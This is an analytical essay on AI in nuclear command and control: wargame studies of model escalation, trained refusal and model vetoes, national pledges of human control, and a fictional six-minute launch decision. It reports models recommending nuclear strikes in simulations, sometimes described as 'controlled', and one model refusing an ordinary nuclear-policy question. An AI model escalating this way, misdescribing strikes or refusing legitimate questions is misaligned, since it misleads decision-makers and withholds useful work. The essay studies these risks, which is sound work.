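| Payne, games without a deadline | Reached the tactical level or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Reached the tactical level or above in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues, single pieces of advice | Fewer than 1 escalation answer in 10,000 |
| Touchent, last round of a game without retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on language and situation |

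A sceptic could say that Touchent measured only whether a model can work out the winning move in a game, and that people sacrifice armies in board games without becoming killers. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a game to get answers from all nine. The refusals are some evidence that the models treat a plain question about nuclear war differently from a game.

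But the objection is less reassuring than it sounds, because military staffs think about war through exercises and hypothetical plans, and much of what they asked a model in peacetime would look like a game. The resulting plans could then stay in the president's satchel for years. A model that holds back only when it treats the question as real would be no safeguard during planning, when most of the work on nuclear options takes place.

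None of the three studies tested the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The tested models differed so much from one another that it would be unwise to guess whether the newest ones behave better or worse. The finding that a model's choice can change with the deadline, the wording or the language will probably hold true for longer than any of the percentages.

### Training a model to refuse

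Developers could try to solve the problem by training models never to support nuclear use. They already train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers human raters prefer. Payne suspects this explains GPT-5.2's caution in games without a deadline, although he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the training made the model slower to use nuclear weapons without ruling them out. The training also seems to have influenced how far GPT-5.2 escalated, because even at the deadline it chose steps short of a full attack.

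More thorough training might produce a model that always refuses. The effect would depend on what it refused to do. If it refused to discuss nuclear use at all, the leader would lose its advice, and his staff could turn to a model that did not refuse. A model can also refuse the wrong requests. Of the eight models in the benchmark, GLM recommended nuclear threats most often, yet it once refused to say whether Russia should join a treaty banning nuclear tests, on the ground that it should not make recommendations on nuclear policy.

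A model could instead always advise against nuclear use, like the officer who dismisses every alarm without looking. Its advice would nearly always be good, but it would give a president no information about the current crisis, and he would soon learn to ignore it. Such a model could still help at the planning stage, because officers would have to argue for a nuclear option instead of finding it already on the list.

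The strongest form of trained refusal would be a veto, in which a launch needed both the president's order and the agreement of a model trained to withhold it. If the model never agreed, the state would have secretly disarmed itself. If it gave way in extreme cases, the veto's reliability would depend on which cases it judged extreme, and GPT-5.2 treated an approaching deadline as extreme enough. An enemy who discovered the veto could exploit the model's restraint, as GPT-5.2's opponents did once they learned that they could safely escalate against it.

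A model's veto would also be harder to justify as legitimate than an officer's disobedience. The officer belongs to the state's chain of command, while the model's refusal would express a judgment that a company's unelected engineers had made in advance for every crisis. The government could also order a different version of the model, which would remove the safeguard from every copy overnight. By contrast, when the Air Force removed Harold Hering, any private doubts among other launch officers remained.

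Copies of one model also share weaknesses, so requiring three of them to agree would protect less than requiring three officers to agree. If a mistake came from their training, all the copies would repeat it, and any disagreement between them might be random.

Whether trained refusal could satisfy the restraint reason depends on why we value human restraint. If we value it only because it prevents nuclear use, it should not matter whether refusal comes from horror or from training. A machine that refused more reliably than people would be the better safeguard, and the restraint reason would no longer require a human to decide. The surveys of the American public suggest that people would not refuse very reliably.

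However, no current evidence comes close to showing such reliability. A launch officer whose willingness to fire depended on whether he was thinking in English or Japanese would surely fail the Air Force's checks on people who handle nuclear weapons. No one can test a model in a real nuclear crisis, and good behaviour in simulations would prove little if the model behaves differently in a game than in a real crisis.

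Refusal by a fixed rule is not enough if we also value human restraint because a person can look at a particular attack and find it unbearable, as Truman did in August 1945. A trained rule would reflect its author's revulsion but would not respond to later events. Opus's answers in Japanese look more like a response to the particular attack, because they refer to the people who would die. But given the same facts in English, Opus launched in most runs, so calling this conviction would be rash.

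For a leader who keeps the final decision, the more immediate danger is that a model's wording weakens his restraint. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A president who read only that description would have had little reason to hold back. The game's accident rule then turned the order into an attack on the enemy's capital and population.

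## What nuclear-armed states have promised since 2022

Nuclear-armed governments have mainly promised that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Fewer have promised that people will also control the warnings and advice behind that decision. Most of these promises would therefore not stop a president's staff from giving him advice like GPT-5.2's, which included "controlled" strikes.

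Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some public statement since 2022, and the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements. None is a treaty, and any of these governments could withdraw its own.

### How the American promise came about

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House. In the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, he recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. He says Pentagon officials found the idea weird because they could not see why anyone would use AI that way. He thinks the promise got into the Nuclear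 Posture Review, a public statement of American nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had more important things to argue about.

In the review, published in October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Biden's National Security Council staff, says in the same conversation that Britain and France adopted versions of this promise later that year.

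Britain, France and the United States made the earliest dated promises. Britain promised in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a late-July working paper for that year's conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the three governments promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

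The working paper does not mention AI. The promise is one of nine items in a list of ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and the three governments call it "long-standing policy", so it applies to ordinary software too. In 2022, machines already did nearly all the work of detecting a launch. "Human control and involvement" therefore presumably means that people supervise the machines or check the results, since it can't mean that people carry out every action that informs a decision. The paper does not specify whether people must supervise or check.

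### Deciding and informing

Herbert Lin's fully automated chain, in which the leader's final approval is the only human step, would satisfy a promise of human control over the decision alone, but not one that covers actions "critical" to informing the decision. This assumes that reading the sensors and ranking the options count as critical, which would be hard to deny.

Presidents Biden and Xi chose the narrower scope in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Vaddi, American officials had worked for a couple of years to get a statement from China. He considers it a win that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he would not call this an agreement.

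| Statement | What people must control or do | Does it reach warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "Political control" of the weapons | Unclear |
| US, Britain and France, July 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions | Yes |
| US posture review, October 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
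| US Congress, Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | No |
| China, November 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility" and control of "relevant weapons systems" | No |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | A "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear |
| US, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |

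Pakistan has supported both scopes. In a statement to the UN, it backed "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Along with the United States, Britain and France, it also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The Blueprint repeats the working paper's phrase about informing and executing decisions.

Even the wider promises leave unclear what a human in the loop for "informing" a president has to do. Under a definition that the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorise specific targets. That definition works for a missile battery but not for a radar or a written summary, which do not attack anything.

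The American wording also changed slightly in May 2026. In its report to the next NPT conference, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", leaving out the earlier words "all actions critical to". The new promise could be broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or weaker, because one person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats it as the same policy, and the drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence.

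It is also unclear whether humans would keep making the decisions after the first nuclear weapon is used. McGuire says the initial decision clearly needs a human, but he expects leaders to delegate once the weapons are flying, and thinks AI might make many of the later choices, possibly including some about nuclear use. Vaddi imagines a president approving "option 1A", after which autonomous systems would hit their targets without his approving each strike. He adds that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now.

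Christopher Ford, who oversaw arms control at the State Department in 2020, discusses "damage limitation" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026). This is the attempt to destroy as many of an enemy's remaining nuclear weapons as possible once all-out war has begun. Ford sees some logic in letting AI run such a campaign by itself, since speed would be almost the only thing that mattered. He admits that this would hardly be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, but doubts that anyone would care by then.

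The American promise is stricter than what Ford or McGuire says might happen, because it applies "in all cases" and covers carrying out decisions as well as making them. If they are right about how leaders would behave, the promise is most reliable before a nuclear war and much less reliable during one.

Governments may also define a command system differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software used for command and control. The American definition also includes planning and decision making. China and the United States could therefore both promise human control of their nuclear command systems but have different tasks in mind.

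### Which reasons the wordings serve

The American promise seems to have been meant to prevent errors. Vaddi says the sentence appeared in the review's discussion of unintended escalation, in a paragraph about what might happen if somebody used a nuclear weapon by accident. The word "informing" also fits the error-catching reason best, because it covers the warning stage, where Stanislav Petrov and the officers at NORAD worked.

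The working paper contains another promise that may matter more. The three governments say their procedures ensure "a deliberate process" that gives leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and think about what to do. Time would help a leader catch an error, weigh the killing and recoil from it. But the governments say their procedures already provide this time, which is hard to reconcile with a six-minute decision.

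More of the wordings reflect legitimacy than any other reason. Britain insists on "political" control, and the American promises concern decisions "by the President". Britain's wording fits awkwardly with its letters of last resort, though. If a prime minister's letter tells a submarine commander to use his own judgment, a human still controls the weapon, but political control ended when the prime minister sealed the letter.

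Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 also takes the president's authority for granted. In it, Congress declared that the use of AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". The word "positive" rules out an arrangement in which missiles launch unless somebody stops them. Unlike the bills on first use and autonomous launch, the section is law, but it only states a policy. A crew that turns its keys satisfies the principle however the president reached his decision, so the section does not rule out merely nominal approval by the president.

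China's wording comes from the responsibility reason. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government wrote that it is essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility", and that human control of weapons should "prevent unauthorized actions". "Ultimate" suggests that someone must answer for what the machine does. It doesn't require that person to have weighed the killing beforehand, and that half of the responsibility reason matters most in a large nuclear war.

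Russia has made a similar statement about military AI in general. In a comment on a UN resolution, it described the human decision-maker as the one responsible for using force. The Arms Control Association dates the comment to December 2024, but the General Assembly passed the resolution only on 24 December, so Russia probably sent the comment later.

In the same comment, Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. The objection is fair for "meaningful", which is vague. But governments could agree on definitions, and a leader can hardly take responsibility for advice that nobody can explain.

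Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference claims, in an unofficial translation, that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. This is the only national promise to mention judgment, which the responsibility reason requires. Whether Russia's claim fits Perimeter depends on how that system works now. A duty officer in a bunker might exercise some judgment, but the leaders who are supposed to oversee him would be dead.

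None of these wordings refers to restraint. No government promises that the person deciding will be free to refuse, or will know who is going to die. States that rely on deterrence have an obvious motive to leave this out, because they want their enemies to believe retaliation is certain. India came closest in October 2026. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), India's delegation stressed that algorithms must not replace human moral agency, but the article quotes its speaker, Manish Tewari, only as endorsing the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans".

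### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it could not easily promise who would control them. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine making the decision, but outsiders cannot tell. Ford thinks further automatic launch systems are unlikely but does not rule them out in North Korea.

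### The UN resolution

Mexico proposed the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in autumn 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, and the General Assembly passed it on 1 December. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), is broader than any national promise. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this and to state that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked states to seek common understandings and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026.

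The preamble is mostly about error. It refers to hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact), automation bias and less time to respond, any of which could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It also quotes the Biden–Xi statement and the French and British promise about informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

France and Britain nevertheless voted against the resolution, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China therefore abstained, and India and Pakistan seem to have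 done the same.

The opponents' reasons differed. The United States also voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, saying it might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, regards the American vote on the nuclear text as consistent with this outlook. That outlook can't explain the French and British votes, because neither country opposed the companion resolution or abstained on it.

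France, Britain and the United States issued a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) on that year's nuclear resolutions. It opens with their commitment to the NPT and to disarmament in stages. The AI resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons "the only absolute guarantee" against their use. It also "demands" human control, which states had so far promised voluntarily. Governments that depend on nuclear deterrence might well object to both the opening and the demand, whatever they thought about AI.

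Secrecy is another likely reason, since a state that published how people oversee its command system might show an enemy where to attack it. The resolution allows for this by asking for information only "without prejudice to national security". Russia's vote is easier to explain, because the resolution does not define "human control and oversight" and Russia dislikes undefined terms.

Some of the doubts came from states without nuclear weapons. Switzerland voted in favour, but in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate says the text does not deal with what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up many of its ambitions to seek a compromise, which the nuclear-weapon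 states then rejected.

### What 2026 added

The NPT conference ended in May 2026 without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). The new American and Russian wordings appeared in separate national reports, while France only referred to its 2022 promise. That autumn, India told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that AI in nuclear command and control raised "real questions". The principle India stated there was narrower than the one its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, had stated in February, which covered "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" and not only the decision to use them.

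In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September, which gives them a place to discuss which actions the Biden–Xi sentence covers.

States without nuclear weapons are the clearest in wanting human control of early warning. At a meeting in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned about AI in "early warning systems" as well as in command systems, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

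### Easy promises and harder ones

Ford calls the Biden–Xi statement "low-hanging fruit". He argues that leaders are unlikely to hand a computer their most important power anyway, so they can easily promise not to. He considers Perimeter the one exception and describes it as a system that can launch by itself, though Yarynich denied that it could.

The promise still has some force, because an American government that built the automated retaliation system Lowther and McGiffin proposed would have to break its word or explain why the system didn't do so. Vaddi and McGuire also point out that China rarely makes any commitment on nuclear policy. But they see the statement as only a start, and Vaddi says it is hard to know whether either country is living up to it, because armed forces keep their use of AI secret.

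McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to summarise the American promise as "no AI in NC3", and expects AI to be hugely useful for detection and early warning. Ford makes a similar case for using AI to advise. A president in a crisis has only a limited menu of prepared attacks. A good AI tool might let him ask for a different one that spares certain targets, and see roughly how many people it would kill. This could allow more moral judgment than six minutes and a short briefing. Ford also accepts that overwhelmed people may stop judging and simply approve what the machine suggests. Either could happen under the promises about informing, which allow the tool as long as people stay in control of it.

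Su and colleagues conclude that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it covers. They suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find destabilising, agree on testing and safety standards, and start with goals they can reach soon. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for "operational safeguards" in place of a broad principle. One such safeguard could be a rule that warning officers must always be able to see the raw sensor readings next to the computer's conclusion. NORAD's officers recognised the false alarms of 1980 this way. A government could promise this without revealing how its software works, though other states would still have to trust it.

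Ford worries most about a danger that none of the promises about nuclear decisions cover. In a conventional war between nuclear-armed states, an AI system that picks targets for military advantage might recommend bombing a command centre that also controls the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy's leaders could then believe that a nuclear attack had begun, or that they had to use their nuclear weapons before they lost them. The AI system could therefore help cause a nuclear war even if humans made every nuclear decision.

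## One final approval tested against the four reasons

The following fictional case would be consistent with a promise to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country has missiles on land and submarines at sea. One night its software combines satellite and radar readings and reports, with 97% confidence, that 300 missiles are heading for its missile fields. Officers in the warning centre see this conclusion but not the readings behind it. The president's staff offer him only the option the software ranked first, a strike on 60 missile bases and command posts. His screen shows how many enemy missiles the strike would probably destroy, but not how many people it would kill.

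The president has six minutes. He proves his identity, asks whether the software's result is certain, and hears the 97% figure again. He then approves, although nobody on the call knows whether missiles are really coming.

### What the approval achieves

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an American army lawyer, repeats a list of nine roles that a "human in the loop" can play, compiled by Rebecca Crootof and two co-authors. The roles include correcting errors, slowing a machine down, taking the blame, and serving as proof that something was done. The president in this case certainly plays the last two.

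His approval meets the thin reading of legitimacy, because the right person gave the order and his code proves it. It does not meet the thick reading, because no one with political authority chose the strike he could accept or reject. DiNapoli cites a test from the philosopher Peter Asaro, under which a decision to kill is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person is accountable for it and has enough time to deliberate. The president is accountable, but he is badly informed and short of time.

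If the alarm was false, everyone will know to blame the president, but there may be no one who understood the decision. The engineers understood the software but knew nothing about this crisis. The planners who designed the strike could not have known what would prompt it, and the president understood neither the software nor the plan. He is more to blame than an operator in a moral crumple zone, because he had years to demand a better system.

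International law might not settle the matter either. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, and left open only an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point to an unresolved question about "putative" self-defence, in which a state uses force because it honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. Lawyers have debated this mostly in connection with cyberattacks. In the invented case, the 97% figure would be the government's best evidence that its mistake was honest.

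The president's approval could not catch an error, because his only evidence was the software's conclusion. The 97% also depends on an assumption he could not see. Suppose the engineers assumed that in a tense period an attack comes on one day in a thousand. If the true figure is one day in a million, the same sensor readings imply a probability of about 3%. Amoroso and colleagues add a psychological reason why a president might defer to the screen. Daniel Kahneman found that people tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is, especially when they are in a hurry.

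The president was legally free to refuse, but nobody told him what would happen if he did. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out more creative solutions, and the president's screen showed only one option. It gave no estimate of deaths, so he also had little on the screen to make him recoil.

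### Changing one thing at a time

Each of the following changes starts from the original case and leaves the rest of it alone.

If the president had twelve minutes instead of six, he could ask more questions, but his staff could answer only from the same screen. He could think longer about the killing, but he still would not know how many people would die. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster detection by AI would provide the extra time, because even a very accurate system may occasionally report an attack that is not happening. Staff would have to check every report, which could use up the time the software had saved.

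In another version, the president still has six minutes, but an officer can report what the radar stations see over a line that bypasses the software. This is the most direct help against error. If radars that should see hundreds of warheads see none, the officer can cast doubt on the 97% in one sentence. The report also partly answers the objection about time, since comparing two results is much quicker than repeating the software's analysis. DiNapoli, who writes about conventional targeting, similarly says that a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. But if the radars confirm the attack, the president still has only one option and six minutes.

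If a defence secretary with a veto sees only the same screen as the president, she is a poor check on the software, but she might still refuse because she finds the strike unbearable. Her veto therefore makes restraint more likely even without new evidence. However, it would also let an appointed official overrule an elected president. A vice president or a leader of Congress would have a better claim to the veto but might be harder to reach.

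The most useful single change is to give the president an option to wait. The staff tell him that he can hold off on any order, make sure a successor is safe, and answer from the submarines if the missiles land. He will know within half an hour whether the attack is real. He can refuse an immediate strike without surrendering, and he has two courses of action to compare, which both the responsibility reason and the thick reading of legitimacy require. If the attack is real, he will lose the land-based missiles and perhaps his life by waiting. A country without submarines or a reachable successor would lose much more.

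The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, one of whom argued that slowness can calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. The organisation concludes that "preserving the option of restraint is itself a policy objective". To preserve that option, staff probably have to rehearse waiting as often as launching. Otherwise waiting will be on the list of options, but nobody will know how to carry it out.

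Suppose next that officers may tell the president they doubt the warning and will not be punished if they are wrong. This would remove one reason for keeping quiet. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator takes the blame for a bad override but can blame the machine for bad advice that he accepts. These officers still have no separate data, though. Petrov could reason that nobody starts a war with five missiles. Three hundred missiles aimed at missile fields look just like the first strike that officers train for, so freedom to object would help much less without separate data.

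The final case removes the president's approval but keeps human assessment. Officers check the satellites and the radars separately, and if they agree that an attack is under way, a plan that the president signed months earlier goes ahead automatically. This arrangement would break the promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024, but it would be much less likely than the original case to start a war because of a faulty chip or sunlight on a cloud. It does badly on the other reasons. The president authorised the plan, but nobody weighs whether to carry it out against this particular enemy, and an officer who wants to stop it can do so only by reporting a real attack as false.

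### What each reason requires

| Reason | Person | Stage | Knowledge | Power to refuse | Is nominal approval enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-catching | Warning officers and analysts | Detection and assessment | Sensor readings that have not passed through the same software | To reject the warning | No |
| Responsibility | A named person who decides | Peacetime planning and the decision | Roughly who would die, for what purpose, and the alternatives | To choose otherwise | No, it only supplies someone to blame |
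| Legitimacy, thin reading | The lawful office-holder | Authorisation | That he is giving the order | None | Yes |
| Legitimacy, thick reading | The lawful office-holder | Planning and the decision | The case for and against | To reject or delay | No |
| Restraint | Anyone whose refusal would stop the launch, above all the leader | The decision, with the crews as a last resort | That people will die, and who they are | To stop the launch alone | No |

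### Where the requirements conflict

No arrangement can fully meet the requirements in every row of the table. Each additional veto guards against a false alarm and gives one more person the chance to recoil, but it makes justified retaliation less certain. With more vetoes, each person can also more easily assume that the others have weighed the killing.

A state could reduce this conflict by using different rules for different launches. If a president wants to strike first, there is usually time to consult, and blocking the order leaves no attack unanswered. Several vetoes would do little harm in that case, though they would somewhat weaken deterrence on behalf of allies. After nuclear explosions have confirmed an attack, the case for a second or third veto is weaker because the risk of a false alarm is small. The hard case is a warning without explosions, when the president may believe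 he has only minutes. The option to wait helps here because the warning may be confirmed or shown to be false before anyone has to decide.

An officer who refuses to fire serves restraint but defies legitimate authority, unless the law or his superiors gave him the power to refuse. Arkhipov had that power if Savitsky really needed his consent to use the torpedo. American launch crews do not have it, but Congress could give it to some officers. Congress would probably find it easier to allow refusals based on doubts about the evidence than refusals based on moral objections, since voters entrusted the moral question to the president.

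The reasons also conflict over how much one person should know. Restraint and responsibility require the leader to think about the people who will die. An officer judging a radar signal should probably not be thinking about them, because if he dreads what the leader might do, he has a motive to call a true warning false. Different people should therefore do these two jobs, but then no one fully understands both the evidence and the killing. The leader does not need to read the radar, but he should at least hear whether the officers disagree and why.

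DiNapoli suggests a trade-off that might ease some of these conflicts. People can control a military system when they design and test it, when they operate it, and when they supervise it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. This works for errors, since well-tested software needs less checking in a crisis, but not for restraint, since testing cannot make up for a president having no real chance to refuse.

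### If a machine were more accurate than any person

Suppose that software misses fewer real attacks than the best team of officers and raises fewer false alarms. The officers can still be useful for catching its errors if they make different mistakes.

Suppose an officer reviews the software's alarms, dismisses half of the false ones, and mistakenly dismisses one in ten of the true ones. If half of all alarms are false, he prevents 25 mistaken launches and blocks 5 responses to real attacks in every 100 alarms. If only one alarm in 100 is false, he blocks about 20 justified responses for each mistaken launch he prevents. Keeping him would be worthwhile only if launching on a false alarm was at least about 20 times as bad as failing to respond at once to a real attack. That may well be true for a country whose submarines can retaliate later, but the officer might do more harm than good in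 a country that could lose its whole arsenal.

If the software gave a false alarm on only one day in a million and real attacks were equally rare, half of its alarms would be false. The error-catching reason therefore stops applying only when false alarms are much rarer than nuclear attacks, or when people can no longer tell which alarms are false.

The legitimacy reason still holds, because it does not depend on accuracy. Software can be right or wrong about whether missiles are in flight, but whether a nation should kill people in response is not a fact it could detect. A legislature might, however, pass a law handing the decision to a machine. People with political authority would then have made a choice, but without knowing anything about the attack, as when a prime minister writes a letter of last resort. This would satisfy the thin reading of legitimacy but probably not the thick one.

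The responsibility reason still applies too. A president could accept a reliable warning and still have to decide how to respond, just as a doctor can rely on a blood test and still have to decide whether to operate. He would even be better able to decide, because he could spend his six minutes on the response instead of wondering whether the attack was real.

More accurate warnings would affect the restraint reason more than the other two, because they would remove some of the doubt that has held people back. Restraint would then depend on people refusing even when an attack is real. This reason would still favour a human unless a trained machine refused more reliably and we cared only about the result.

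### What recent proposals would protect

An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks proposes that states set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, instead of only promising human oversight. Such a limit directly serves the error-catching reason, but a fully automatic system could meet it. Compliance would also be hard to test. To be 95% confident that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 years, a state would need about 30,000 years of operation without one (3 ÷ 0.0001). Engineers would have to estimate the risk from component tests and simulations, which would leave out any failure they had not thought of.

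*Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes fail-safe reviews as periodic, comprehensive reviews of a state's nuclear weapon systems that look for ways to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. According to the Initiative, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney chose Jeane Kirkpatrick to chair an independent committee on the subject in the early 1990s. Congress required a new review in 2022, and it ended in 2024. Each state can review its own systems, so no treaty is necessary.

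The traditional measures are coded locks, safety switches that prevent detonation, and the rule that no single person can launch or detonate a weapon. They protect against accidents and unauthorized launches, so they serve the error-catching reason and thin legitimacy. All of them would have worked as intended in the invented case.

Reviews that considered AI could go further. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that reviewers can no longer assume that human judgment is central or that they can test a system adequately. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends asking whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether responsibility is clearly assigned, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. The second question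 serves the responsibility reason, though it might identify only a person to blame. The third question would help with restraint if reviewers asked it about the president as well as the technicians.

The European Leadership Network also says that decision-makers must, at minimum, know which assessments come from AI, be able to challenge their assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard the assessments. The president in the invented case had the authority but not the time, and he could not have challenged the 97%. These conditions support every reason except thin legitimacy, which is already satisfied. They do not require decision-makers to know who will die, so they protect restraint less well than the other reasons.

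Limits on the software have narrower effects. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) proposes keeping AI early-warning tools physically disconnected from launch authority and banning AI from choosing nuclear targets. The disconnection prevents a machine from starting a war by itself, but it would not change the invented case, where a president must approve the strike. The ban would make the staff plan the strike themselves, so at least some people would have thought about what it would hit, but they could still offer the president only one option.

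Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a similar red line against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He also proposed a military hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents, which might help the president more. If the president has time to call the other government, the call could expose an error or give both leaders a reason to hold back.

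Another group of proposals aims mainly to give leaders more time. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) urged states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and move away from launching on warning. Such changes could help with every reason nominal approval fails, but only if leaders have independent evidence to examine and real alternatives to consider.

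The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing the people and the AI system together in realistic conditions. A government could run the six-minute case as an exercise, with a mix of simulated attacks and false alarms, and count how often the president approved a strike in response to each. If he approved strikes equally often for both, his approval would add nothing to the software's accuracy. The exercise would also need some attacks that he had good reason not to answer at once. Otherwise, if he approved a strike after every true warning, the results wouldn't show whether he had judged well each time or had never considered refusing.
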